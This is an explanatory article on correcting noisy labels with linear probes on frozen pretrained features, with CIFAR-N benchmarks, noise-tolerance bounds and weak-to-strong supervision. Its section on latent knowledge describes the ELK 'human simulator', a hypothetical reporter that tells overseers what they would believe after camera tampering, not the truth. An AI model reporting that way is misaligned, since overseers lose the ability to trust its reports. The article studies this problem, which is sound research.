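# Using a Model's Internal Features to Correct Noisy Labels

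## How a model's features can be more accurate than the labels

Most machine learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph marked "dog" or a sentence marked ungrammatical. Some labels are wrong because a person hurried or a weak program generated them, and a model that fits its labels closely will reproduce the mistakes. A model that has already learned from a great deal of other data can help avoid this, because one of its internal features may match the true classes more closely than the labels do. Even poor labels can be enough to find that feature.

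*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which this idea first failed and then worked. Wang and Zhang took 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as dog and frog, and replaced 40% of the labels with a random wrong class. They ran each photograph through EfficientNet-B0, an image network already trained to classify the large ImageNet collection, and kept the 1,280 numbers it computes just before its final classifying step. They trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers with the damaged labels, then tested it on 10,000 new photographs with correct labels. It got 49.0% right, which is worse than the damaged labels, 60% of which were correct. When they restricted the classifier to about 60 directions in the 1,280-dimensional space, the ones along which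 the photographs vary most, it got 85.0% right. A classifier trained on entirely correct labels got 88.8%.

A noisy label is a label that may be wrong, whatever its source. A clean label is one that researchers treat as correct and usually hold back for scoring. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. A feature is a property of the input that can be read from the activations, often as a direction, meaning a weighted sum that is, for example, high for dogs and low for everything else. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns such weights while the network itself stays frozen. Pretraining is the network's earlier training on other, usually much larger data. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the network's own weights using the new labels, so wrong labels can damage the features as well as cause the wrong ones to be chosen. Denoising means producing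 predictions that are closer to the clean labels than the noisy labels were.

Pretraining can use labels, as it did for EfficientNet-B0, which learned from ImageNet's human-labeled images, including many of dogs and birds. Learning such classes in advance seems to explain at most part of the benefit of pretraining. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported a similar benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 labels even with CIFAR-related classes removed from the pretraining images.

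The kind of error matters at least as much as the amount. A random error is one that nothing in the model's features predicts, like the replacements above. A systematic error follows a pattern that the features can predict, as when an annotator calls every husky a wolf. The research literature divides label noise a little differently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the usual models, which are symmetric noise, where every label has the same probability of flipping to another class; class-conditional noise, where the probability depends on the true class; and instance-dependent noise, where it also depends on the particular example. The paper creates instance-dependent noise by degrading the input. For example, lowering the contrast of a dog photograph removes the fur and snout until only a silhouette remains,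 and "cat" becomes a plausible label. Such an error is systematic, as defined here, for a model whose activations register low contrast.

People don't make labeling mistakes at random, though random flipping is convenient for experiments. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of artificial noise with human labels for a set of CIFAR-10 images, each labeled around 50 times. Labels from imperfect classifiers, whose mistakes depend on the image, were closer to the human distribution than symmetric or class-conditional flips at every noise level tested. The difference was modest. At the lowest noise level, the classifier labels were at a distance of 0.180 from the human distribution, compared with 0.207 for symmetric flips and 0.196 for class-conditional flips.

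### A majority vote among similar examples

Suppose a pretrained network gives 100 photographs of dogs such similar activations that a simple classifier has to treat them alike. Each label is wrong independently with probability 0.3. The number of wrong labels then has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 4.6, and for the majority to be wrong it must reach 51:

$$P(X \ge 51) = \sum_{j=51}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.3^{j}\, 0.7^{100-j} \approx 0.000009,$$

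or about one chance in 110,000. (An exact tie is slightly likelier, at 0.000013.) A classifier that gives the whole cluster its most common label will almost certainly get all hundred photographs right, though some thirty of their labels are wrong.

The improvement in accuracy comes from the clustering, which was in place before any labels were added. If the network grouped only five dogs together, the majority label would be wrong 16% of the time, and if it put every photograph in its own group, the error rate would stay at 30%.

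With more than two classes, the labels can be much worse than this, because the true class only has to be the most common label, not a majority. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that in a ten-class problem with evenly spread errors, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels until 90% of the labels are wrong. Learning that classifier near the limit takes very many examples, however.

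If the error rate stays at 30% but the annotator labels seven in ten clusters perfectly and mislabels every photograph in the other three, the vote returns the original labels unchanged. This is true for any cluster size, and more labels from the same annotator don't change the result.

### What survives a least-squares fit

Real activations seldom fall into tidy clusters, and a probe does not literally count votes. A second calculation covers the smoother case. Let $y$ be the vector of true values for $n$ examples, let $y + e$ be the noisy labels, and let the columns of the matrix $X$ hold $k$ linearly independent features. Least squares finds the weighted sum of features closest to the labels, and its fitted values are

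$$\hat{y} = H(y + e), \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ projects any vector onto the span of the features, which is the set of all weighted sums of the features. If the true labels $y$ lie in that span, then $Hy = y$, and the fitted values differ from the true labels only by $He$.

If the entries of $e$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of $e$ is $n\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of $He$ is $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$, and a projection onto $k$ dimensions has trace $k$. So the expected share of the squared error that survives is

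$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert He\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2} = \frac{k\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

With 50 features and 1,000 examples, 5% of the squared error remains after fitting if the errors are independent. But if $e$ lies in the span of the features, then $He = e$ and all of it remains, however large $n$ is. An annotator's errors are probably a mixture of the two. If a tenth of the squared error lies in the span and the rest is independent, 14.5% remains at these sizes, and adding more labels from the same source can't bring it below 10%.

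Flipped class labels need a small adjustment, because their errors do not average zero. Suppose two classes are coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each label is flipped with probability 0.3. The average noisy label is then $0.4y$, so the error has a predictable part, $-0.6y$, which the projection keeps in full. This part is harmless because it shrinks the fitted values without changing their signs. The remaining random error has variance 0.84, and the projection keeps a share $k/n$ of that variance. With 50 features and 1,000 examples, this leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 around a signal of 0.4. The fitted sign is then wrong for between 2 and 3% of the examples, assuming the features spread their influence evenly. With 500 features it is wrong for about 27%, hardly better than the 30% error rate of the labels. A predictable error does damage when it makes the wrong label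 more common than the right one for some recognisable kind of example.

This explains much of the gap between 49% and 85%, at least qualitatively (Wang and Zhang used logistic regression and ten classes, so the formula does not apply exactly). With 5,000 images, going from 1,280 directions to 60 cuts $k/n$ from 26% to 1.2%. This removes little of the information that separates the classes, since the leading 40 directions already hold 98.7% of the measured separation between the class averages. Two other networks in the same study have 512 directions each, and their unrestricted probes lost 19 and 20 points to the 40% noise, compared with 40 points for EfficientNet-B0. Randomly chosen directions were enough to recover 27 of the 36 points that EfficientNet-B0 regained, so most of the gain came from using fewer directions and the rest from choosing better ones. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025)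 derives the same kind of rate for fine-tuned models, replacing $k$ with the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is roughly the number of directions the task effectively uses.

### Selecting a feature, and three questions about it

The central claim is that when a pretrained model already has a feature that separates the true classes, we need the labels only to identify that feature, not to train the model to learn it.

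Selecting a feature the model already has takes much less information than teaching it a new one. Suppose someone compares candidate features with 1,000 two-class labels, 30% of them randomly wrong. A feature that matches the truth perfectly agrees with about 70% of the labels. An unrelated feature agrees with about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so it would have to score more than twelve standard deviations above its average to be selected instead. If the mistakes are systematic, however, the model may have another feature that predicts the annotator's labels, including the mistakes. That feature can agree with all 1,000 labels, in which case it is selected over the accurate one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) start from the same reasoning in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a weak model labels data for a stronger one.

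It helps to separate three questions: whether the feature exists, whether the labels select it, and whether anyone can check the result without clean labels.

On existence, the least-squares picture has a term left over. If the features cannot fully express the truth, the squared error of the fit is

$$\lVert \hat{y} - y\rVert^2 = \lVert (I - H)y\rVert^2 + \lVert He\rVert^2,$$

and better labels reduce only the second part. A probe trained on clean labels therefore gives a rough ceiling. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained probes on images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, using frozen activations from DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels. With clean labels the linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) of 62.2%. A small two-layer classifier on the same activations reached 68.4%, so a low score for a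 linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. Still, a good many lesions stay out of reach of either classifier for reasons that have nothing to do with label noise.

In the same experiment, when Li and Wang flipped 40% of the labels at random, the linear probe's score fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, even though the activations were frozen. Class sizes probably explain part of this drop. The collection has 12,875 ordinary moles and 239 dermatofibromas, a rare benign growth. If 40% of all labels flip evenly to the other seven classes, about 740 moles are labeled "dermatofibroma", while only about 143 real dermatofibromas keep that label. Even purely random noise can therefore make most of a rare class's labels wrong, and the majority vote then depends on the features clearly separating the rare class from the common one.

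Checking looks easiest in experiments, because researchers nearly always have clean labels. Wang and Zhang used clean test labels to find the best number of directions. When they chose the number with 1,000 clean validation images instead, the probe restricted to those directions scored 84.1%. An ordinary probe on all 1,280 directions, with a penalty on large weights tuned on the same images, scored 85.9%. They therefore present the restriction as a diagnostic tool and recommend the penalty for practical use.

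If the label errors are random, one can compare classifiers without clean labels. When 30% of held-out labels are wrong, a two-class classifier with true accuracy $a$ agrees with them at a rate of $0.3 + 0.4a$. This rate rises with $a$, so the noisy labels rank classifiers correctly even though they understate each one's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tuned their classifiers on noisy labels in this way. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. A classifier that copies an annotator's mistakes scores better on held-out labels from that annotator than a correct classifier does, and one cannot detect this from the noisy data alone.

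### Noisy labels and latent knowledge

Research on learning from noisy labels goes back at least to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. Much of it changes the learning procedure by reweighting examples, estimating how often one class is mislabeled as another, or discarding suspicious labels. Another approach is pretraining. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* found that pretrained networks lost performance more slowly than networks trained from scratch as the share of corrupted labels rose. It also found that a label-correction method gained more from pretraining than from twice as many trusted labels. In the simplest version of this approach, Zhu and colleagues take features from a network that was not trained on the noisy labels and fit a linear classifier to those labels as if they were all correct.

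The other line of research comes from AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report from the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the model's outputs. The report's running example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan that looks good to them. Some plans look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People cannot tell this from the footage, but the model predicted the misleading footage correctly, so its internal state must contain information about the tampering.

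The obvious remedy is to train a second output, which the report calls a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from that internal state. People supply training answers only for cases simple enough for them to be confident. Two very different reporters would pass this training because they agree on the simple cases. The direct translator puts what the model represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. When the camera has been skilfully doctored, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

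If the training answers are flawless, the two reporters fit them equally well, and other tendencies of the training process determine which one emerges. If the answers contain systematic errors, the human simulator can copy them and so achieve a lower loss than the direct translator. Avoiding this problem therefore "requires zero systematic error", as Christiano and colleagues put it. In the earlier notation, this is the case where $e$ lies in the span of the features. A model with good features for what people believe can express $y + e$ as readily as $y$. A reporter that copies the labels then has zero squared error on the training data, while one that gives the truth has a squared error of $\lVert e\rVert^2$.

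Christiano and colleagues did not think wrong labels were the deepest difficulty, and they listed several possible remedies. One could penalise only answers that a person confidently judges wrong, train a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken, or find the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. They also expected that training could tolerate some wrong labels if it naturally favoured the direct translator. They suggested that a reporter needing only 10,000 examples could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

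In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 40% of labels that were wrong were random replacements, so the model had no feature that a probe could use to copy them. The 2021 report deals with systematic error and seeks a method that works in the worst case, where translating the model's internal state into human terms may take a more complicated computation than simulating a person. According to the report, the problem would be fairly simple if one neuron represented the presence of the diamond, although a researcher might still mistakenly choose a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also distinguishes what is true from what a human thinks. It trains a model under many grades of oversight so that, at deployment, a user can ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve.

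The danger that a model will learn the labeller's mistakes depends on which features it has and how salient they are, meaning how easy they are to find in its activations. Burns and colleagues caution that their own tests may understate this danger, since a strong model may have no ready feature for a small model's mistakes, while future models will probably have salient features for human behaviour. Probes face a similar ambiguity even when all their training labels are correct. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) note that a probe trained where a model answers truthfully may pick up either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the training labels fit both. To find out which one the probe has learned, a researcher needs correctly labelled examples where the two differ.

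## Human-mislabelled images and a frozen image model

People's labelling mistakes are harder for a probe to average out than random label replacements. Researchers usually study these mistakes with CIFAR-N, which Wei and colleagues released in 2022. It adds new human labels to the training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The original labels serve as the clean ones.

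Three people relabelled each CIFAR-10 image, and *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich et al., 2024) lists the ways to train on their labels. A researcher can use only the first, second or third label, of which 17 to 18% are wrong, or take a majority vote, which leaves 9% wrong. The hardest set, "Worst", uses a wrong label wherever any of the three is wrong, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong. If the mistakes were independent, about 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label, so the mistakes fall on the same images somewhat more often than they would by chance. CIFAR-100N has one label per image, and 40.20% of them are wrong.

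### Two steps and a leaderboard

Zhu and colleagues tested their two-step procedure on these labels. They extracted features with a network that was not trained on the noisy labels, then fitted a linear classifier as if every label were correct. They call the second step noise-ignorant empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the labels as given.

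Zhu and colleagues' main feature extractor was DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million images. The classifier was ordinary logistic regression. They chose its two settings, the penalty on large weights and the number of optimisation steps, by cross-validation on the noisy labels. They compared it with ProMix, ILL, PLS and DivideMix, which together held the top three places on the CIFAR-N leaderboard for every label set. These four methods are much more complex, and most of them sort or correct doubtful labels while a network trains.

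| Training labels | Share wrong | Linear probe on DINOv2 | ProMix | Best of ILL, PLS and DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.01% | 98.69% | 97.65% | 96.40% |
| CIFAR-10N, first label | 17.23% | 98.80% | 97.39% | 96.06% |
| CIFAR-10N, second label | 18.12% | 98.65% | 97.55% | 95.98% |
| CIFAR-10N, third label | 17.64% | 98.67% | 97.52% | 96.10% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Worst" | 40.21% | 95.71% | 96.34% | 93.78% |
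| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 83.17% | 73.79% | 73.25% |

The probe scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by a little over a point on the milder CIFAR-10 sets and by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N. On "Worst", it scored 0.63 points below ProMix. The denoising was still large there, since the probe classified 95.71% of new images correctly even though fewer than 60% of the training labels were correct.

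Majority voting halves the number of wrong labels, yet the probe did no better with the majority labels than with a single person's. A plausible reason is that voting mostly removes mistakes that only one person made, which the probe averages out anyway. The remaining errors are shared by two or three people and are more likely to follow something visible in the image.

Human errors hurt the DINOv2 probe more than random ones. When Zhu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the probe scored 99.10%, compared with 99.25% on clean labels. The human "Worst" labels contain almost the same share of errors but lowered its score by 3.5 points. Artificial errors that depend on the image also did more harm than random ones. The probe scored 93.35% with 40% of the labels wrong in this way and 74.67% with 50% wrong, but 99.11% with 50% random errors.

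### Raw pixels and whole networks

To see what the features contribute, Zhu and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear classifier directly to the pixel values. It classified 41.37% of test images correctly with clean labels, 40.45% with 40% random errors and 38.43% with the "Worst" labels. The classifier is too inflexible to memorise many individual labels, so wrong labels have little effect on its accuracy. But no weighted sum of pixel values separates cats from dogs well, so the classifier is inaccurate even with clean labels.

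A ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, can fit wrong labels one by one when all its layers learn from the noisy labels. Its accuracy on clean test images falls as the share of wrong labels grows.

Good starting features don't prevent this. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues first trained a probe on frozen features, then fine-tuned the whole network on the noisy labels. The table gives test accuracies for several starting points.

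| Feature extractor | CIFAR-10, clean labels, frozen | "Worst", frozen | "Worst", whole network adjusted | CIFAR-100, clean labels, frozen | CIFAR-100N, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, learned from ImageNet labels | 90.17% | 85.32% | 71.88% | 71.79% | 62.89% |
| ResNet-50, learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 92.54% | 87.85% | 65.00% | 69.88% | 57.98% |
| DINOv2, small version | 96.09% | 91.14% | 67.42% | 83.82% | 72.46% |
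| DINOv2, main version | 99.25% | 95.71% | – | 92.85% | 83.17% |

With clean labels, fine-tuning improved the accuracy of every extractor it was tried on. The ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 90.17% to 95.94%, for example, and the small DINOv2 from 96.09% to 98.23%. With the "Worst" labels, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 13 to 24 points. Freezing the network therefore gives up some accuracy when the labels are good, and someone who doesn't know how bad the labels are can't be sure which choice is better. Freezing and fine-tuning were about equally accurate for the ImageNet ResNet-50 when 17 or 18% of the labels were wrong, but for the small DINOv2, freezing was already more accurate at 9%.

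### Relative signal strength

The error rate alone does not determine whether noisy labels can teach the right answer. Zhu and colleagues define a quantity that does, one image at a time. Take two classes, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an image with features $x$ truly belongs to the first class. This can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a blurred photograph may fit either class. Let $\tilde\eta(x)$ be the probability that the image's noisy label names the first class. The relative signal strength is

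$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta(x) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

Suppose that 90% of images that look a certain way are dogs and the rest are cats, and that 60% of their noisy labels are "dog". The margin over 50% falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the relative signal strength is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. With enough of these labels, a learner will still settle on "dog", the right class. If only 45% of the noisy labels are "dog", the fraction is $-0.05/0.4$. This is negative, so the relative signal strength is zero, and more labels of this kind only make a learner more confident in "cat".

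The second case can occur even when most labels are correct. If annotators call half of these dogs "cat" and never call a cat "dog", they mislabel 45% of the images and produce that noisy probability of 0.45.

With more than two classes, let $\eta_i(x)$ and $\tilde\eta_i(x)$ be the clean and noisy probabilities of class $i$. The definition compares the lead of the most likely class over each class $j$ in the noisy labels with the same lead in the clean ones, and keeps the smallest ratio:

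$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as infinity. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy label names the three classes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the smallest ratio is $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0) = 0.3$. If the most likely noisy label is wrong, the numerator is zero for that label's own class, and the relative signal strength is zero.

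### Bounds on what noisy labels can teach

Let $R(f)$ be the share of clean labels that a classifier $f$ gets wrong, and $R^*$ the lowest share any classifier could get wrong. Let $\tilde R(f)$ and $\tilde R^*$ be the same quantities for noisy labels. Choose a threshold $\kappa$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of images whose relative signal strength is no higher than $\kappa$. On those images a classifier may do as badly as possible, which adds at most $\varepsilon$ to its error. On all other images, the definition guarantees that a mistake's cost in clean terms is at most $1/\kappa$ times its cost in noisy terms. Together these give

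$$R(f) - R^* \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\tilde R(f) - \tilde R^*\right).$$

The term in brackets is an ordinary learning problem, because the learner does have noisy labels and can make it small by fitting them. For a classifier $\hat f$ that makes the fewest errors on $n$ noisy labels, standard theory bounds that term and leads to

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)] - R^* \;\le\; \varepsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right).$$

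Here $V$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the family contains the best possible classifier for the noisy labels. A linear classifier on raw pixels has a small $V$ but is far from meeting that assumption. A whole ResNet-50 probably comes close to meeting it, but its $V$ is enormous. With good frozen features, a linear classifier can come close to meeting the assumption while $V$ stays modest.

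The lower bound applies to every method that learns from noisy labels alone. For the hardest problem with given $\varepsilon$, $\kappa$ and number of classes $K$, the expected excess error is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ again hides a constant. The first term comes from a simple construction. Imagine a group of images, making up a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, whose noisy label is always "cat". Their true class might be cat, dog, frog or any other, and the training data would look exactly the same in each case. Whatever a method answers, there is a true class for which it is wrong, and even random guessing is wrong a share $(K-1)/K$ of the time.

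The two bounds nearly match, so no method can guarantee much better worst-case results than ignoring the noise, over all problems with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$. The theorem doesn't account for the extra information a learner has if it is given some clean labels or can safely assume something about how the annotators err.

### Why ten classes can tolerate almost 90% wrong labels

Suppose that every image has a definite true class and that errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. If a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, the correct label has probability $1-r$ and each wrong label has probability $r/9$. The correct label leads as long as $1 - r > r/9$, which means $r < 0.9$, and the relative signal strength is

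$$\mathcal{M} = (1 - r) - \frac{r}{9} = 1 - \frac{r}{0.9}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs. If 85% of the labels are wrong, about 750 of these images keep the label "dog" and about 472 receive each of the other nine labels, so "dog" is still the most common label. At 90%, each label appears about 500 times, so the labels no longer help a model learn which images show dogs.

The experiments of Zhu and colleagues follow this pattern. Their DINOv2 probe scored 95.50% with 80% random errors, 76.91% with 85%, and 10.13% (chance level) with 90%. The drop before the threshold comes from limited data. Going from 40% to 85% wrong labels reduces the relative signal strength $\kappa$ from 0.56 to 0.056. The second term of the bounds shrinks as $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ grows, so a learner needs about a hundred times as many labels to keep the same guarantee.

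Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise when the most likely noisy label is the most likely true label for every image. If every image has a definite true class, immunity only requires the correct label to be more common than any other label for each kind of image. If some images are ambiguous, only evenly spread errors guarantee immunity. Human errors are not evenly spread, so human labels lack this guarantee, and one has to estimate how often the most likely human label is wrong.

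Zhu and colleagues estimated how often the "Worst" labels favour the wrong class by training one DINOv2 probe on clean labels and another on noisy ones, then comparing their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that this happens for at most 4% of images. That is far below the 40% error rate, which explains why the probe did so well. However, the estimate depends on how well the noisy-label probe fits, and better-fitting probes exist.

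### Classifiers that do not ignore the noise

Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, a loss whose penalty grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in contradicting a label. Wrong labels can therefore shift the classifier's weights substantially. Several alternative losses cap or flatten that penalty. Zhu and colleagues tried one of them, the sigmoid loss, on the same DINOv2 features. It raised accuracy on "Worst" from 95.71% to 96.66%, just above ProMix, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100N from 83.17% to 82.03%.

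Di Salvo and colleagues found much larger differences using the Large version of DINOv2. On "Worst", a linear classifier with ordinary cross-entropy scored 93.20%, and the best of their alternative losses scored 98.28%, close to the 99.4% that most of these classifiers reached with clean labels. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy scored 83.10% and another of these losses did best with 86.25%, compared with about 93.4% with clean labels. Since a classifier trained only on the "Worst" labels can get fewer than 2% of images wrong, part of the estimated 4% probably reflects an imperfect fit. The theory does not rule this out, because it concerns a learner that counts mistakes on the noisy labels, and a capped loss is arguably closer to that than cross-entropy is.

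The paper's own method requires no training. For each new image, it finds the training images with the most similar activations and takes a vote of their labels, giving less weight to labels that differ from those of similar images. It scored 97.21% on "Worst" and 85.44% on CIFAR-100N.

The vote has its clearest advantage when data are scarce. With 50 images per class and 60% random errors, the cross-entropy probe scored 68.41% and the weighted vote 93.08%. With 100 images per class, they scored 81.17% and 96.79%. Zhu and colleagues' probe, trained on the full 50,000 images with the same share of errors, scored 99.02%. The $k/n$ calculation predicts this pattern for a linear probe on about a thousand features.

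### How much credit the feature extractor deserves

The leaderboard comparison gives the DINOv2 probe a large advantage in data, because DINOv2 was trained on 142 million extra images. Di Salvo and colleagues describe the result as a probe on high-quality features beating a deep network trained from scratch. Ignoring the noise looks like a mediocre method when the extractor is a ResNet-50 or the small DINOv2. With either ResNet-50, the same two-step procedure scores below ProMix on all six label sets, and even below DivideMix. The small DINOv2 also scores below ProMix on all six, though it comes within 1.4 points on CIFAR-100N.

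The extractor contributes less to the resistance to noise. When clean labels were replaced with the "Worst" labels, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the ImageNet ResNet-50, 4.7 with the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images, 5.0 with the small DINOv2 and 3.5 with the main DINOv2. On CIFAR-100N the losses ranged from 8.9 to 11.9 points, and the ImageNet ResNet-50, the weaker of the two older extractors on CIFAR-10, lost the least. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the overall accuracy in their results to the quality of the features, and the slow decline to fitting a simple classifier on top of them. The experiment by Wang and Zhang showed that the decline is slow only if the classifier has enough data or a suitable penalty.

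An extractor's training method seems to affect the quality of its features at least as much as its number of parameters or training images. Di Salvo and colleagues applied their nearest-neighbour method to eight extractors with the original CIFAR labels. On CIFAR-10, a masked autoencoder with 303 million parameters, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, scored 82.99%, slightly below the 84.09% of a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters. A version of CLIP with 304 million parameters, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scored 95.65%. DINOv2 scored 98.70% with 87 million parameters and fewer than half as many training images as CLIP. The gap between CLIP and DINOv2 was nearly 14 points on CIFAR-100. However, the extractors differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method.

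### Later tests of pretrained features

An extractor can also learn from the noisy dataset's own images, since only the labels are unreliable. *Contrast to Divide* used this kind of self-supervised pretraining as a first stage for existing noisy-label methods, and reported a gain of more than 27% over the best earlier result on CIFAR-100 with 90% noise. *Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) tested the pretraining by itself. A ResNet-18 was trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, and then the whole network was fine-tuned on noisy labels. With 80% random errors, it scored 57.16%, compared with 33.67% for a network that started from ImageNet weights and 27.28% for one trained from scratch. On human labels with about 40% errors, the pretraining raised accuracy from 72.73% to 78.71% for CIFAR-10N and from 43.91% to 47.60% for CIFAR-100N.

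Szczecina and colleagues conclude that pretraining on the dataset's own images substantially outperforms both ImageNet and DINOv2 pretraining at high noise. Their conclusion applies to networks whose weights keep changing during training on the noisy labels. With the same 80% of random errors, Zhu and colleagues' frozen probes scored 82.03% on ImageNet features, 89.11% on features learned from CIFAR images and 95.50% on DINOv2 features. The networks and training schedules differ, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are so large that fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. Among the frozen ResNet-50s, pretraining on the dataset's own images was better than ImageNet pretraining on CIFAR-10 but about five points worse on CIFAR-100N.

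Ignoring label noise does more harm when the images are harder to classify. Li and Wang also compared eight training methods on their frozen DINOv2 features of skin lesions. With 40% of the labels flipped evenly, a two-layer classifier that ignored the noise had a balanced accuracy of 45.4%. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a classifier close to the predictions it made before it began to fit wrong labels, reached 55.6%. When labels were flipped between similar diagnoses, such as melanoma labelled as an ordinary mole, early-learning regularisation no longer had an advantage (53.3% against 53.6%), and a method that filtered out suspicious labels did best at 56.7%. The best method therefore depended on the kind of error, which someone who has only noisy labels may not know.

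It is less clear whether a better extractor remains better when labels are wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' frozen tests, the four extractors ranked in the same order on clean labels, "Worst" and CIFAR-100N. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found the opposite on chest X-rays. Networks that started from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, were the most accurate with clean labels. With 40% label noise, they kept 86.3% of their score, compared with 90.2% for those that started from DINOv2, and they also fell behind networks pretrained on ImageNet.

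The broadest test so far supports the first pattern. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed about 10,000 training runs with nine image networks on ten sets of satellite and aerial images. The task was to classify every pixel, for example as burned or unburned land. They damaged the training labels in four ways that imitate real mapping errors, such as shifted outlines and missing objects, and scored the fine-tuned networks on clean labels. The networks' ranking with clean labels predicted their ranking with damaged ones, and no choice of pretraining data made a network consistently more robust. For two versions of DINOv3, one trained on satellite images and one on pictures from the web, the loss in accuracy was the same to within three points on eight of nine datasets. That margin is wide, since the whole loss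 may be only five points. With a margin of a fifth of the loss, Saif and colleagues could show that the losses were equivalent on only four of the nine.

They also trained on real imperfect labels, taken from older maps and automatic products, and compared the loss of accuracy with that caused by artificially corrupted labels of similar overall quality. The real labels reduced accuracy more on four of the five datasets where they could make this comparison.

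## Weak models labelling data for stronger ones

The labeller can also be a model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small models (the weak supervisors) label data for much larger ones (the strong students). This setup stands in for a problem they expected people to face later. If an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't reliably judge whether the code is safe, so some of their labels will be wrong. Replacing the person with a small model makes the problem easier to study, because researchers have clean labels for the tasks and can measure how much harm the errors do.

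A small model's mistakes are rarely random, because it computes each label from the same text or image that the stronger model sees. Burns and colleagues hoped that the stronger model's features for the task would be more salient than any features that predicted those mistakes.

### Three training runs

Each experiment has three training runs. The researchers first train the small model on clean labels and have it label new examples. They then train the large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on clean labels, to estimate how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. They call this result the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three models' accuracies on clean test labels:

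$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as clean ones.

The simplest case uses images. AlexNet, an image network from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%, labelled photographs from ImageNet. The students were linear probes on frozen features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which also learned without labels. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on 40,000 photographs and tested them on 10,000 others. They used two versions of DINO, a ResNet-50 and a more capable vision transformer called ViT-B/8. The ResNet-50 probe reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with clean labels. The ViT-B/8 probe reached 64.2% and 74.9%. The two PGRs are therefore

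$$\frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6} = \frac{4.1}{7.1} \approx 58\%, \qquad \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 42\%.$$

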